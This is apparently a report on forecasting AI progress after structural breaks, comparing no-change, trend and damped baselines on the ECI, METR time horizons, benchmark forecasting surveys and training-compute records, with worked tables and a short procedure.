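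Averaging loses its advantage when breaks are frequent. Eklund and colleagues simulated a mean that shifted every second period on average, by up to 1 in either direction. The ratio was 0.46 for window averaging, 0.18 for a rolling window of 20, and 0.13 for fast exponential weights. When the mean shifted by up to 0.6 about once every hundred periods, the ratios were 0.96, 0.97 and 1.01, respectively. An earlier paper, *Forecasting in the Presence of Recent Structural Change*, mathematically derived the same ranking for frequent random shifts but found no clear ranking for a single fixed break.

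The best window also changes over time. Kapetanios, Price and Stone found in *Forecasting GDP in the presence of breaks* that shortly after the financial crash it was best to ignore almost all data more than three years old, but that later it was better to use a longer history again. A forecaster who shortened the window because of a break should lengthen it as new data come in.

### Breaks in trend

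Most of these remedies work best when the level or mean has shifted. For a change in the growth rate, Castle and colleagues propose looking at the pattern of the errors. An outlier produces one large error and then none. Only a change in growth makes the old trend line's errors keep growing, so a run of growing errors with the same sign indicates that the growth rate has changed.

After one significant error, the forecaster adds a model term that explains only that observation and leaves the old trend unchanged. If the next error is also significant and larger, the forecaster tests whether a new trend starting at the break can replace the separate terms for the two observations, and whether it does so better than a step. If it does, the forecaster uses the new trend until another large error appears.

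One error can support very different forecasts, so the method normally requires a second. Suppose a score is 6 points above the old trend line. The forecast for the next period is on the line if the score was a one-off, 6 points above it if the level has jumped, and 12 points above it if growth has changed permanently. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025), in *Forecasting UK Inflation over 2021–2024*, also use a logarithmic trend, in which the extra growth fades. This trend multiplies the first error by log 3/log 2, or 1.58, so the forecast is 9.5 points above the line.

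To test the method, Castle and colleagues simulated 10,000 series with 80 observations before the break. When growth per period changed by at least four times the noise, the first forecast error was significant more than 90% of the time. When it changed by twice the noise, the second error was significant that often. A new straight trend gave the best forecasts after one observation if the change was at least twice the noise, and after two observations if the change was more moderate. Treating the latest observation as a one-off, which left later forecasts unchanged, was slightly worse than doing nothing. When there was no break, adding a new trend made forecasts a little worse, even after four observations.

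They then applied the method to monthly British consumer prices from 2021 to early 2024, when inflation rose above 9% and fell again. They found four changes of trend and made only seven large errors. In spring 2022, two errors were enough to select a new trend, which then forecast prices 16 months ahead with an RMSE of 0.47%. It also captured the first eight falls in annual inflation after the peak, though partly because the forecasts were compared with the high prices of a year earlier. *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2025) reports substantial improvements on the Bank's projections.

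This is encouraging, but the researchers worked with hindsight. They looked at a chart and then dated the second break to two months before the first large error. Another of their papers, *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend* (2026), confirms in simulations that two or three periods can be enough, and applies the method to British money demand after a 1984 change in the law.

A model that describes a break well can still forecast badly. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024), in *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, fitted two models to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the pandemic lockdowns. One predicted each month from the month before and fitted the collapse very poorly. The other had seven extra terms for the sudden movements and fitted closely, but the simple model forecast the next 18 months much better. Because the simple model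 had no terms for the break, its estimates moved toward a no-change forecast, which adapts quickly. The extra terms in the other model accounted for a change in the level but not for a change in how each month depended on the last. Similarly, a model's close fit to the ECI's pause in 2023 is weak evidence about the ECI's future.

### What works with ten scores

A frontier series may have only ten records at irregular dates, and most of the methods above need more data than that. It helps that the series has no seasonal pattern to remove.

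Intercept correction works best because it needs only one new score and the old slope. Differencing once also works if the forecaster multiplies the old yearly growth by the elapsed time rather than by the number of releases. Differencing twice does not work, because two records can be weeks apart, and the noise between them then looks like very fast growth or none.

Rolling windows and exponential weights should be defined by calendar time rather than by number of observations. A window of 20 observations would cover the whole history of the series, and a burst of releases would shorten the period it covers even if the pace of progress had not changed. Averaging forecasts from windows of one, two and three years is still practical.

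The method for breaks in trend works more slowly on AI data than on prices. In spring 2022, the first error in British prices was about eight times its standard error. A rise in the ECI's growth from 8 to 15 points a year would add only 1.75 points to the expected error each quarter, less than the noise of 2 points. Even if the old line were known exactly, it would take about five quarters for the error to have a 90% chance of being significant at the 1% level. If the old line is fitted to ten quarterly scores, the expected error after a year is 7 points and its standard error is 2.8, a ratio of 2.5, which is below the 3.4 needed for significance.

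Evidence of faster growth can take a year to appear, as the records after o1 show. The gap between the record and the old trend line was 8.4 points in December 2024, 10.0 in June 2025 and 14.4 in December 2025. The errors have the same sign and are growing, as the method requires. But the difference between two scores has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the increase of 1.6 by June was well within the noise. The increase of 6.0 by December was about twice the standard error, which is reasonable evidence of faster growth.

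### A short procedure

1. Fit a line to the scores from before the suspected break, all from one version of the measure, and estimate the typical noise around it.
2. Compare the latest gap with the noise. If it is much smaller, keep the line. If the two are about equal, add half the gap to later forecasts. If the gap is clearly larger, restart from the latest value.
3. Keep the old slope at first, and write down the gap from the old line at each new record.
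4. If the gaps stay about the same size, treat the break as a jump. If they keep growing for about a year, by more than noise would explain, treat it as a change in growth.
5. While the evidence is unclear, use a growth rate halfway between the old slope and last year's growth. Once a change in growth is likely, average the rates over one, two and three years.
6. For a frontier series, replace any forecast below the current record with the record itself.

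## How the baselines have performed on AI capability measures

The examples above show how each baseline should behave after a break of known size. With real AI data, the forecaster doesn't know the size and has few scores to test on. The evidence comes from a few backtests, which forecast from past dates using only the data up to each date, and from predictions published before the results came in.

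### Eight curves on four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested which kind of trend would have best predicted AI progress. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index that combines several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. On each measure it compared eight curves, listed below from slowest to fastest implied growth.

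| Curve | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Straight line | Growth is constant |
| Reasoning split | Reasoning and conventional models each follow their own line |
| Line with at most one bend | Growth may have changed once (the BIC decides) |
| Log-augmented line | Growth rises, but only with the logarithm of time |
| Quadratic | Growth rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | The index rises as a power of time greater than 1 |
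| Exponential | Growth rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | The index becomes infinite on a finite date |

The test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted every curve to the models released up to June 2024 and measured the errors on later models. It then added the next model and repeated the process until the data ran out. It measured the RMSE at five horizons, from the next model to all models within a year, and decided in advance that six months would be the main one.

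The reasoning split performed best on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On all three, reasoning models started above the older line and then improved two to three times as fast. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line performed best, with no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training methods may not improve scores on this benchmark, because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

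The reasoning split won only narrowly. Epoch AI checked each ranking by leaving out one model at a time, or one tenth of the days, and kept every curve that beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several of the accelerating curves also did well on each of the three measures, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. This uncertainty matters most for long forecasts, because a quadratic and a hyperbola may be almost identical for six months and very far apart three years later. A test at six months therefore gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

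The split also benefits from hindsight. No reasoning models existed in June 2024, so someone fitting a curve to data up to then could not have drawn a separate line for them. Ho and colleagues note that every model that advanced their capability frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. A trend fitted to data up to that date is therefore tested only on reasoning models, which are almost absent from the data used to fit it.

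The study ranks eight trend curves against one another, and none of them is flat, so it can't show that any of them beats a no-change forecast. By a rough calculation, a no-change forecast would have an RMSE of about 4.3 points if the ECI rose by 15 points a year and new models came out evenly over the six months.

The error of a no-change forecast would also depend on which of Epoch AI's four versions of the data is used. In one version, each data point is a model that set a record on release, so a no-change forecast is always too low, and the weeks in which nothing beat the record are not counted. Another version carries the best score forward day by day, so a no-change forecast would be exactly right until the next record. A third uses the main numbered releases of three companies, and the fourth is a daily series that rises in a straight line from one record to the next. Epoch AI's conclusions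 about trends hold in all four versions, but the result of a comparison with a no-change forecast might not.

### Fixed models on newer questions

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (October 2026) does include a no-change forecast. Thomas, Block and Goldblum tested 19 open-source models on 12 sets of dated material, such as patents, court decisions and medical papers. They scored each model on the material from each year or month, then tried to predict its score on the next period from its scores on earlier ones.

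The table gives the mean absolute error in percentage points. The last column is for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that grows every month. The historical mean is the plain average of all earlier scores, which is in effect what an ordinary benchmark result is. Exponential smoothing is a weighted average that favors recent scores and has no trend. ARIMA is a standard family of statistical models that predict a series from its own past values. Chronos-2 is an AI model trained to forecast time series of all kinds.

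| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Damped trend | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| ARIMA | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| No change | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

The no-change forecast had an error about a third lower than the historical mean's on yearly data and about a fifth lower on monthly data. The linear trend's error was 38% larger than the no-change forecast's on the yearly data but 12% smaller on the monthly data. On LiveCodeBench, the linear trend and the no-change forecast had nearly the same error.

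Noise probably explains much of this difference. A monthly score uses fewer questions than a yearly one, and a no-change forecast carries forward all of the latest month's random error. Exponential smoothing also has no trend, but on the monthly data it did better than the linear trend and almost as well as Chronos-2. The gain over no change therefore seems to come mostly from averaging several months rather than extending a slope. On the yearly data, where some series had only five earlier scores, estimating a slope made forecasts less accurate overall.

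This result does not show that no change is a good forecast for the AI frontier. Thomas and colleagues tested the same models on newer material, whereas a frontier series tracks the best score on a fixed set of questions as new models come out. A fixed model's score can rise or fall as the material gets newer. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did worse on recent scientific citations than on old ones, but better on recent news. The best score on a fixed benchmark cannot fall. It can also change much more, as on OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, where it rose by 48 points in 2025. A fixed model's score moved by only about 2 points from one year to the next.

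The study's one lesson for frontier forecasts is that the baseline with the smaller error is not always more useful. At monthly resolution, the no-change baseline predicted scores more accurately than the historical mean but was worse at picking the best model. Most of its advantage in accuracy came from errors that all the models shared. When Thomas and colleagues removed those errors, its improvement over the historical mean fell from 20% to 3%.

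### How people's forecasts compared

People have also predicted benchmark scores in public contests since 2021. When the starting score is known, it is easy to work out how a no-change forecast would have done on the same question.

Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran one of the first contests, with paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind. In August 2021, the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, was 6.9%. Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that the forecasters predicted 12.7% for 30 June 2022 and that the record that day was 50.3%. Their forecast was 37.6 points too low, and a no-change forecast would have been 43.4 points too low, so their skill relative to no change was only 0.13.

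But a model called Minerva set that record on the day the question closed. If the question had closed one day earlier, when the best score was still about 7%, a no-change forecast would have been almost exactly right and the forecasters would have been nearly 6 points too high.

Treating the jump as a new trend produced forecasts that were much too high for the next year. By June 2023 the MATH record was 69.6% (Steinhardt 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). A no-change forecast from 50.3% was 19 points too low. Repeating the previous year's rise gives 94%, which is 24 points too high, and repeating it in logits gives 93%. Steinhardt's own forecast was only slightly too high, with the outcome at its 41st percentile. Steinhardt had listed specific improvements that might raise the score, such as larger models and better prompts, and estimated how much each would add.

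Most forecasters of this period underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of general forecasting). According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts gave 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

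The same review found that individual participants failed to beat either a no-change forecast or a simple trend. This result covers all 38 settled questions, including ones on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and climate technology, so it is easy to misapply to AI. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that barely moved, and a no-change forecast is hard to beat on those. For example, the superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tons of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. The median of all participants' forecasts did better than individuals, with weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast and no evidence that it beat the trend.

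A survey of 421 people at the end of 2024 allows a cleaner comparison on AI alone. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the starting scores, the median forecasts for the end of 2025 and the outcomes. The last two columns are calculated from these figures, and a positive error means the forecast was too low. RE-Bench measures machine-learning research on a scale where 1 is human-expert level, and the other scores are percentages.

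| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Outcome | Error of no change | Error of median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 71.7 | 88 | 80.9 | 9.2 | −7.1 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35 | 62 | 82 | 47.0 | 20.0 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5 | 60 | 72.6 | 48.1 | 12.6 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 24 | 40 | 40.7 | 16.7 | 0.7 |

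The median forecast beat the no-change baseline on all five measures. Over the four percentage benchmarks, its mean error was 10 points, compared with 30 for the baseline, which is a skill of 0.67. The baseline's starting scores include those of OpenAI's o3, which was announced while the survey was getting under way. With the scores from before o3, such as 2% on FrontierMath, the same forecasts would have a skill of 0.75, because an outdated starting value makes the baseline easier to beat.

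The same people did worse than a no-change forecast on a slower series, the share of Americans who consider technology the country's most important problem. They expected the share to reach 2%, but it went from about 0.45% to 0.63%, so their error was almost eight times as large as the no-change forecast's.

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, did much worse at forecasting METR's time horizon in 2026. On 14 January the longest horizon was about 5 hours. Cotra recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Three weeks later Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and its estimated horizon was 12 hours. At a steady growth rate toward 24 hours, models would not have reached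 12 hours until late July.

Cotra dropped the January forecast within weeks and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, Cotra again calls that forecast clearly too conservative.

Cotra's first forecast, a median of 24 hours, now looks better than it did in March. In November, the best models on METR's new tasks could handle work that takes a person about a week. If that means 40 hours, a no-change forecast from January was too low by three doublings, Cotra's first forecast was too low by about 0.7, and the revised forecast of 100 hours was too high by at least 1.3. METR's trend for models since 2023, as published before January, gives 26 hours, almost the same as Cotra's median. These figures are rough because the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks, but they suggest that Opus 4.6's score, with its very wide interval,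 was too uncertain to justify a fourfold change in the forecast.

Two wider reviews disagree on whether people underestimate AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated it most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies had overestimated it, slightly. Todd's own figures for the end of 2026, which were meant to continue the trend, were also too low.

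The scenario *AI 2027*, on the other hand, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both worked on the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. They later raised this to about 75%. If the scenario predicted 100 units of progress and 65 occurred, its error was 35 units, smaller than the 65-unit error of a no-change forecast, which gives the scenario a skill of 0.46. At 75% the skill is 0.67, the same as that of the survey's median forecast.

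### A forecast from April 2025

The scores Epoch AI publishes for the ECI make it possible to compare a no-change forecast with a full set of mechanical trends on a frontier series, which none of these records does. Suppose a forecaster on 30 April 2025 had to predict the highest score as of 18 November, 202 days later. The highest score on 30 April was 147.1, set by o3.

The old slope is 6.4 points a year, from ten conventional models that were all out by then. Four reasoning models had set records, and the line through them rises by 15.6 points a year. The record itself had risen by 19.5 points in the past year and by 10.4 points a year over the past two. To extend the old slope from the latest value, for example, the forecaster calculates

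147.1 + 6.4 × 202/365 = 150.6

The damped trend starts from the latest value and uses growth of 15.6 points a year, damped by φ = 0.9 per quarter. The table also includes the compromise suggested earlier for unclear cases, which sets growth halfway between the old slope and last year's growth.

On 17 November the record was still GPT-5 Pro's 150.3. On 18 November Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1. The table gives the errors for both days. The last column repeats the exercise for the next 202 days, starting from Gemini 3 Pro's score and ending on 8 June 2026, when the record was 161.7.

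| Baseline | Forecast for 18 Nov. 2025 | Error, 17 Nov. | Error, 18 Nov. | Error, 8 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 147.1 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
| Old line extended | 140.2 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 18.0 |
| Old slope from the latest value | 150.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| Halfway between the old slope and last year's growth | 154.2 | −3.9 | −1.1 | 2.3 |
| Random walk with drift, one year | 157.8 | −7.5 | −4.8 | −0.4 |
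| Random walk with drift, two years | 152.8 | −2.5 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Trend fitted to all records | 150.0 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Post-break trend | 155.8 | −5.4 | −2.7 | 1.6 |
| Damped trend | 154.4 | −4.1 | −1.3 | 2.7 |

With a deadline of 18 November, the no-change forecast did worse than every other baseline except the old trend line. With a deadline one day earlier, it had a smaller error than five of the other eight baselines, including the post-break trend. As with Minerva, the ranking depends on whether the deadline falls just before or just after a new record.

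Scoring every day reduces this problem. Over the first 202 days, the mean absolute error was 0.5 points for the old slope extended from the latest value, 1.7 for no change and 2.7 for the post-break trend. The record rose by only 3.2 points in the first 201 of those days, or about 6 points a year, so forecasts using the post-break trend of 15.6 points a year were too high for months. Over the next 202 days the record rose by 8.7 points, and the post-break trend was the most accurate, with a mean error of 1.0, compared with 2.6 for the old slope and 4.3 for no change.

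Extending the old slope from the latest value beat no change in both periods, whether scored daily or on the final day. This was the most consistent result in the exercise, and it agrees with the earlier calculation that no change wins only if growth falls below half its old rate. The choice between the old slope and a faster one is much less clear. The old slope did better by daily error in the first period, the post-break trend did better in the second, and neither result would have been easy to predict.

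The estimate of the old slope depends on which models and dates are included. A line through the five records set before September 2024 rises by only 2.3 points a year, because the record hardly moved in the year after GPT-4. A forecast made with that slope in April 2025 would have been 4.7 points too low on 18 November, compared with 2.5 points for the higher slope. The higher slope comes from Epoch AI's conventional series, which continues to February 2025 and includes models that did not set an overall record.

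### What makes such tests misleading

The exercise above uses scores that nobody had in April 2025 and that Epoch AI has since re-estimated. Rescaling all the scores would not change the ranking of the baselines, because it would multiply every error by the same factor, but revising one important model's score could affect the comparison. The 90% interval for o3 runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and moving its score from one end to the other would change the no-change error on 18 November from 7.7 points to about 4.6.

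Recorded outcomes also change. Epoch AI first put the best OSWorld score for 2025 at 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the median forecaster's error from 6.3 points to 12.6. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports an update in June 2026 that dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, long after the survey had used the old version to settle its question. A fair backtest should use the scores as they stood on the forecast date, if they are available. Otherwise, it should at least repeat the test with older and newer editions of the data and report whether the ranking changes.

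Overlapping forecasts make the evidence look larger than it is. If someone makes a six-month forecast of the ECI at the start of every month, the release of o1 in December 2024 affects the results of all six forecasts made from July to December, so a baseline that handles o1 well is counted as a success six times. Epoch AI's test on the ECI covers June 2024 to April 2026, which is long enough for only three six-month periods that don't overlap. The WeirdML V2 test is long enough for two.

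Three periods are too few to show reliably which baseline is more accurate. Suppose one baseline's error is on average 2 points smaller than another's, but the difference varies from period to period with a standard deviation of 4 points. A standard 5% test would need about 31 separate periods to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At six months each, those periods would span more than 15 years, and the process driving AI progress is unlikely to stay the same for that long.

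Adding more measures provides limited independent evidence, because the same models appear in most of them. The reasoning split's wins on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index are therefore only partly independent. Costa had this problem when trying to forecast AI milestones. Repeated observations depended so heavily on a few sources, and so few records connected capability with resources, that the project became an audit of the data.

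Another danger is choosing the curve after seeing the results. In the table above, the random walk with two years of drift has errors of only 0.2 and 1.2 points, but a forecaster in April 2025 had no reason to prefer two years over one, and the one-year version was off by 4.8 points in the first period. With nine baselines and two periods, one of them was likely to look good by luck. The same problem applies on a larger scale to Epoch AI's study, which compared eight curves on each measure in several versions of the data. Its check for close competitors is sensible, but leaving out one model at a time can't show how the curves would rank over a different two years.

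The person running the test should choose the curves, windows, starting dates and target dates before looking at any errors, and include a no-change forecast from the same starting value. Target dates should come from the calendar, not from the release of a notable model. If the series is a frontier, the tester should also score the days between records.

Forecasts published in advance avoid most of these problems, and nobody can choose them to fit the results. Epoch AI's extended reasoning line was 0.7 points too low for GPT-6 Astra's September record, while a no-change forecast from Claude Fable 5's score was 3.5 points too low. This is only one result, and it falls on the date of a new record, which favors the trend.

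## Choosing a baseline for training compute

Forecasters can usually check an ECI forecast against the outcome, but they may never be able to check a forecast of training compute, because many developers no longer publish how much they used. A few very large training runs also determine the record. Errors are best measured in powers of ten.

### Missing and revised estimates

Costa looked for compute estimates for 62 AI systems released up to August 2026. All 35 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, have an estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models do not, including every closed model from 2026. Costa warns against treating these gaps as random, because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open.

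Missing estimates of training compute favor the no-change forecast. If nobody publishes an estimate for a new run, the record among known runs stays the same and a flat forecast looks right, whether runs have stopped growing or developers have only stopped disclosing them.

Epoch AI estimates some missing training compute values from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to estimate a new model's compute from its score. The final estimate is the median across all available benchmarks. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. If training compute grows 5 times a year, a factor of 2.2 is about half a year's growth.

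These errors are unlikely to cancel out over time. Developers keep finding ways to get higher scores from the same compute, so a curve based on older models tends to overestimate the training compute of newer ones. For this reason, Epoch AI did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro. Epoch AI also avoids the method for reasoning models, which use extra computation when they answer.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year used under 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. Some of the models below 10²⁶ set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

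Anthropic had made a similar correction in 2025, after the business professor Ethan Mollick published a piece about new AI models. The company told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated that the model used 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a third of that amount.

Even a disclosed number can be hard to compare with others. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes compute estimates on the forum LessWrong, discussed the new figure in a comment on backslashN's *Shortform* (2026). Nesov had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 8-bit arithmetic, and now considers a figure about a quarter of that. Chips can do 8-bit operations faster than 16-bit ones, so the same count can represent different amounts of hardware. Totals also depend on whether they include the training that follows a model's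 initial training on text, as Anthropic's does.

As with METR's time horizons, bias in outsiders' estimates distorts the measured growth rate only if the bias changes over time. If the estimates were accurate in 2023 but three times the true values by 2026, measured growth of 5 times a year would correspond to real growth of about 3.5 times a year.

### The trend of 2018

OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018) is the best-known extrapolation of training compute. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows about 200,000-fold in five years. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, a rate that gives about 3,000-fold growth in five years. Starting from the same value, the two forecasts differ by a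 factor of 64 after five years.

The largest training run in OpenAI's data was for AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing itself. It used roughly 2 × 10²³ operations. In May 2023, five years after OpenAI published its analysis, the largest known run was GPT-4's, which Epoch AI estimates used 2.1 × 10²⁵. The table compares three forecasts for that date that someone could have made in May 2018, all starting from AlphaGo Zero's total.

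| Assumed growth | Forecast | Error | Error in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10²³ | 100 times too low | 2.0 |
| 5 times a year | 6 × 10²⁶ | 30 times too high | −1.5 |
| 11.5 times a year | 4 × 10²⁸ | 1,900 times too high | −3.3 |

The no-change forecast was off by a factor of 100 and still beat the fitted trend easily. This agrees with the earlier rule that no change beats a restarted slope only if growth falls to less than half its old rate. For a series that grows by ratios, the rule applies to the logarithms, so the threshold is the square root of the old yearly growth factor. That factor was 11.5, so no change wins if growth falls below 3.4 times a year. The record grew by about 2.5 times a year.

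That figure is well below Epoch AI's 5 times a year, mainly because it starts from AlphaGo Zero, an exceptionally large run for its time. GPT-3, three years later, used only about as much compute. A forecaster who restarts a trend from such a run treats a single project's budget as typical. For the same reason, even the forecast with the more cautious slope of 5 times a year was 30 times too high.

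The choice of models also affected OpenAI's slope. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites an estimate that training compute grew by a factor of 4 to 5 a year over the decade to 2024. That decade includes several of the years in which OpenAI had found growth by a factor of 11.5 a year. Part of the difference is therefore a slowdown, and part arises because OpenAI fitted its line to a small number of record-setting results. Such a line can rise faster than the training compute of the typical leading model for years, but only while someone keeps paying for exceptionally large runs.

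### Grok 4 and the flat record

The known record for training compute has risen in a few large steps since GPT-4. Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra raised it to about 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023. It stayed there for 14 months, until xAI's Grok-3 reached 4.6 × 10²⁶ in February 2025, more than nine times as much. xAI's Grok 4 followed in July 2025 with about 5 × 10²⁶, which is no real increase given the uncertainty of both estimates.

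Epoch AI's summary of key findings, which links to poll data from July 2026, still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. That entry may be out of date, because the same summary lists the largest data center as having the power of 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while Epoch AI's November 2026 figures include one more than twice that size. Poleg, who charts the running maximum from Epoch AI's database in *Frontier training compute*, also cautions that recent values may change.

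If Grok 4 still held the record in July 2026, a no-change forecast made on its release was exactly right a year later. A forecast using growth of 5 times a year gives 2.5 × 10²⁷, which is five times the actual record. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the growth rate, 4 to 6 times a year, gives 2 to 3 × 10²⁷, so even the low end is four times the actual record.

This is a single test, and starting it on the day of a new record favors the no-change forecast, because the next record is often a long time away. The next table uses calendar dates instead. Each forecast is for one year ahead and starts from the record as of that date. Errors are in powers of ten, and a positive error means the forecast was too low.

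| Forecast date | Record then | Record a year later | Error of no change | Error of 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 0 | −0.70 |
| 1 July 2024 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 0.96 | 0.26 |
| 1 January 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1 July 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.04 | −0.66 |

The mean absolute error is 0.50 for no change and 0.48 for growth of 5 times a year, so the two are practically tied. Any growth factor between about 1.1 and 9 gives the same 0.48, because a steeper slope reduces the errors in the two middle rows by exactly as much as it increases them in the other two. Absolute error on this test is therefore no help in choosing between slow and very fast growth.

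The RMSE does favor growth, at 0.52 compared with 0.69 for no change, because it gives more weight to the tenfold misses. A growth factor of about 3.2 would minimize it. But one release, Grok-3, accounts for nearly all of the change in both middle rows, so the four forecasts provide little more evidence than one observed jump and two observed standstills.

A single undisclosed run could reverse the result for the past year. On a log scale, the midpoint between Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ and the trend's 2.5 × 10²⁷ is 1.1 × 10²⁷. If any developer had completed a larger run than that by July 2026, the trend was more accurate than the flat forecast. By early December 2026 the trend had reached 4.9 × 10²⁷, which raises the midpoint to about 1.6 × 10²⁷, roughly three times the size of Grok 4's run.

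Developers had the hardware for it. The largest data center in Epoch AI's November figures, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Each H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40% of full speed, a fairly typical rate in training, the site could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations a day. It could match Grok 4's total in ten days and reach 1.6 × 10²⁷ in a month.

But companies have had reasons not to use their chips that way. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* says they put much of their compute into experiments to find better training methods, since a long, expensive run is worthwhile only if the method is right. Grok 4 used more training data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. The figures for Anthropic are also consistent with a real pause in the growth of the largest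 training runs. Kaplan's statement covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, but the largest, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guesses about 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5, which is less than Grok 4 used, and 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a larger model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

The known record for training compute was probably close to the true record in mid-2025 and may be well below it now. A no-change forecast of the known record is a reasonable guess for a few months ahead, but its success over the past year is weak evidence that the largest runs have stopped growing.

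### The largest run, the leading models and all AI chips

"AI compute" can mean the compute used in the largest training run, the compute used in the typical training run for a leading model, or the total computing power of the world's AI chips. These have grown at different rates, and those rates changed at different times.

| Series | Growth | Change in growth |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | About 24-fold from GPT-4 to Grok 4 | Almost flat since February 2025 |
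| Leading language models | 5 times a year since 2020 | None in Epoch AI's trend |
| Largest data center | Doubling every 7 months since August 2024 (3.3 times a year) | None since then |
| New AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times a year since 2024 | Down from about 6 times in 2023 |

Epoch AI's growth estimate of 5 times a year comes from language models that rank in the top five for training compute. Because the estimate uses several models at a time, one exceptional run affects it less than it affects the record. However, it requires developers to disclose some information about most of those models, and it is sensitive to errors like the ones Kaplan described. If the 2026 values turn out to be too high, Epoch AI will have to lower the slope as well as the level.

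New chip sales had the clearest break. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* describes a surge in 2023 followed by steadier growth. Epoch AI connects the surge with the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and with Nvidia's H100 chip. A forecaster who extended the growth of 2023 for two years would have predicted a 36-fold increase in quarterly sales. The actual increase was about 6-fold, so the trend forecast was 5.8 times too high and a no-change forecast was 6.3 times too low. Over two years, the two errors are equal if the new annual growth factor is the square root of the old one. They were almost equal here because the old factor was 6, whose square root is 2.45, and the new factor was 2.5.

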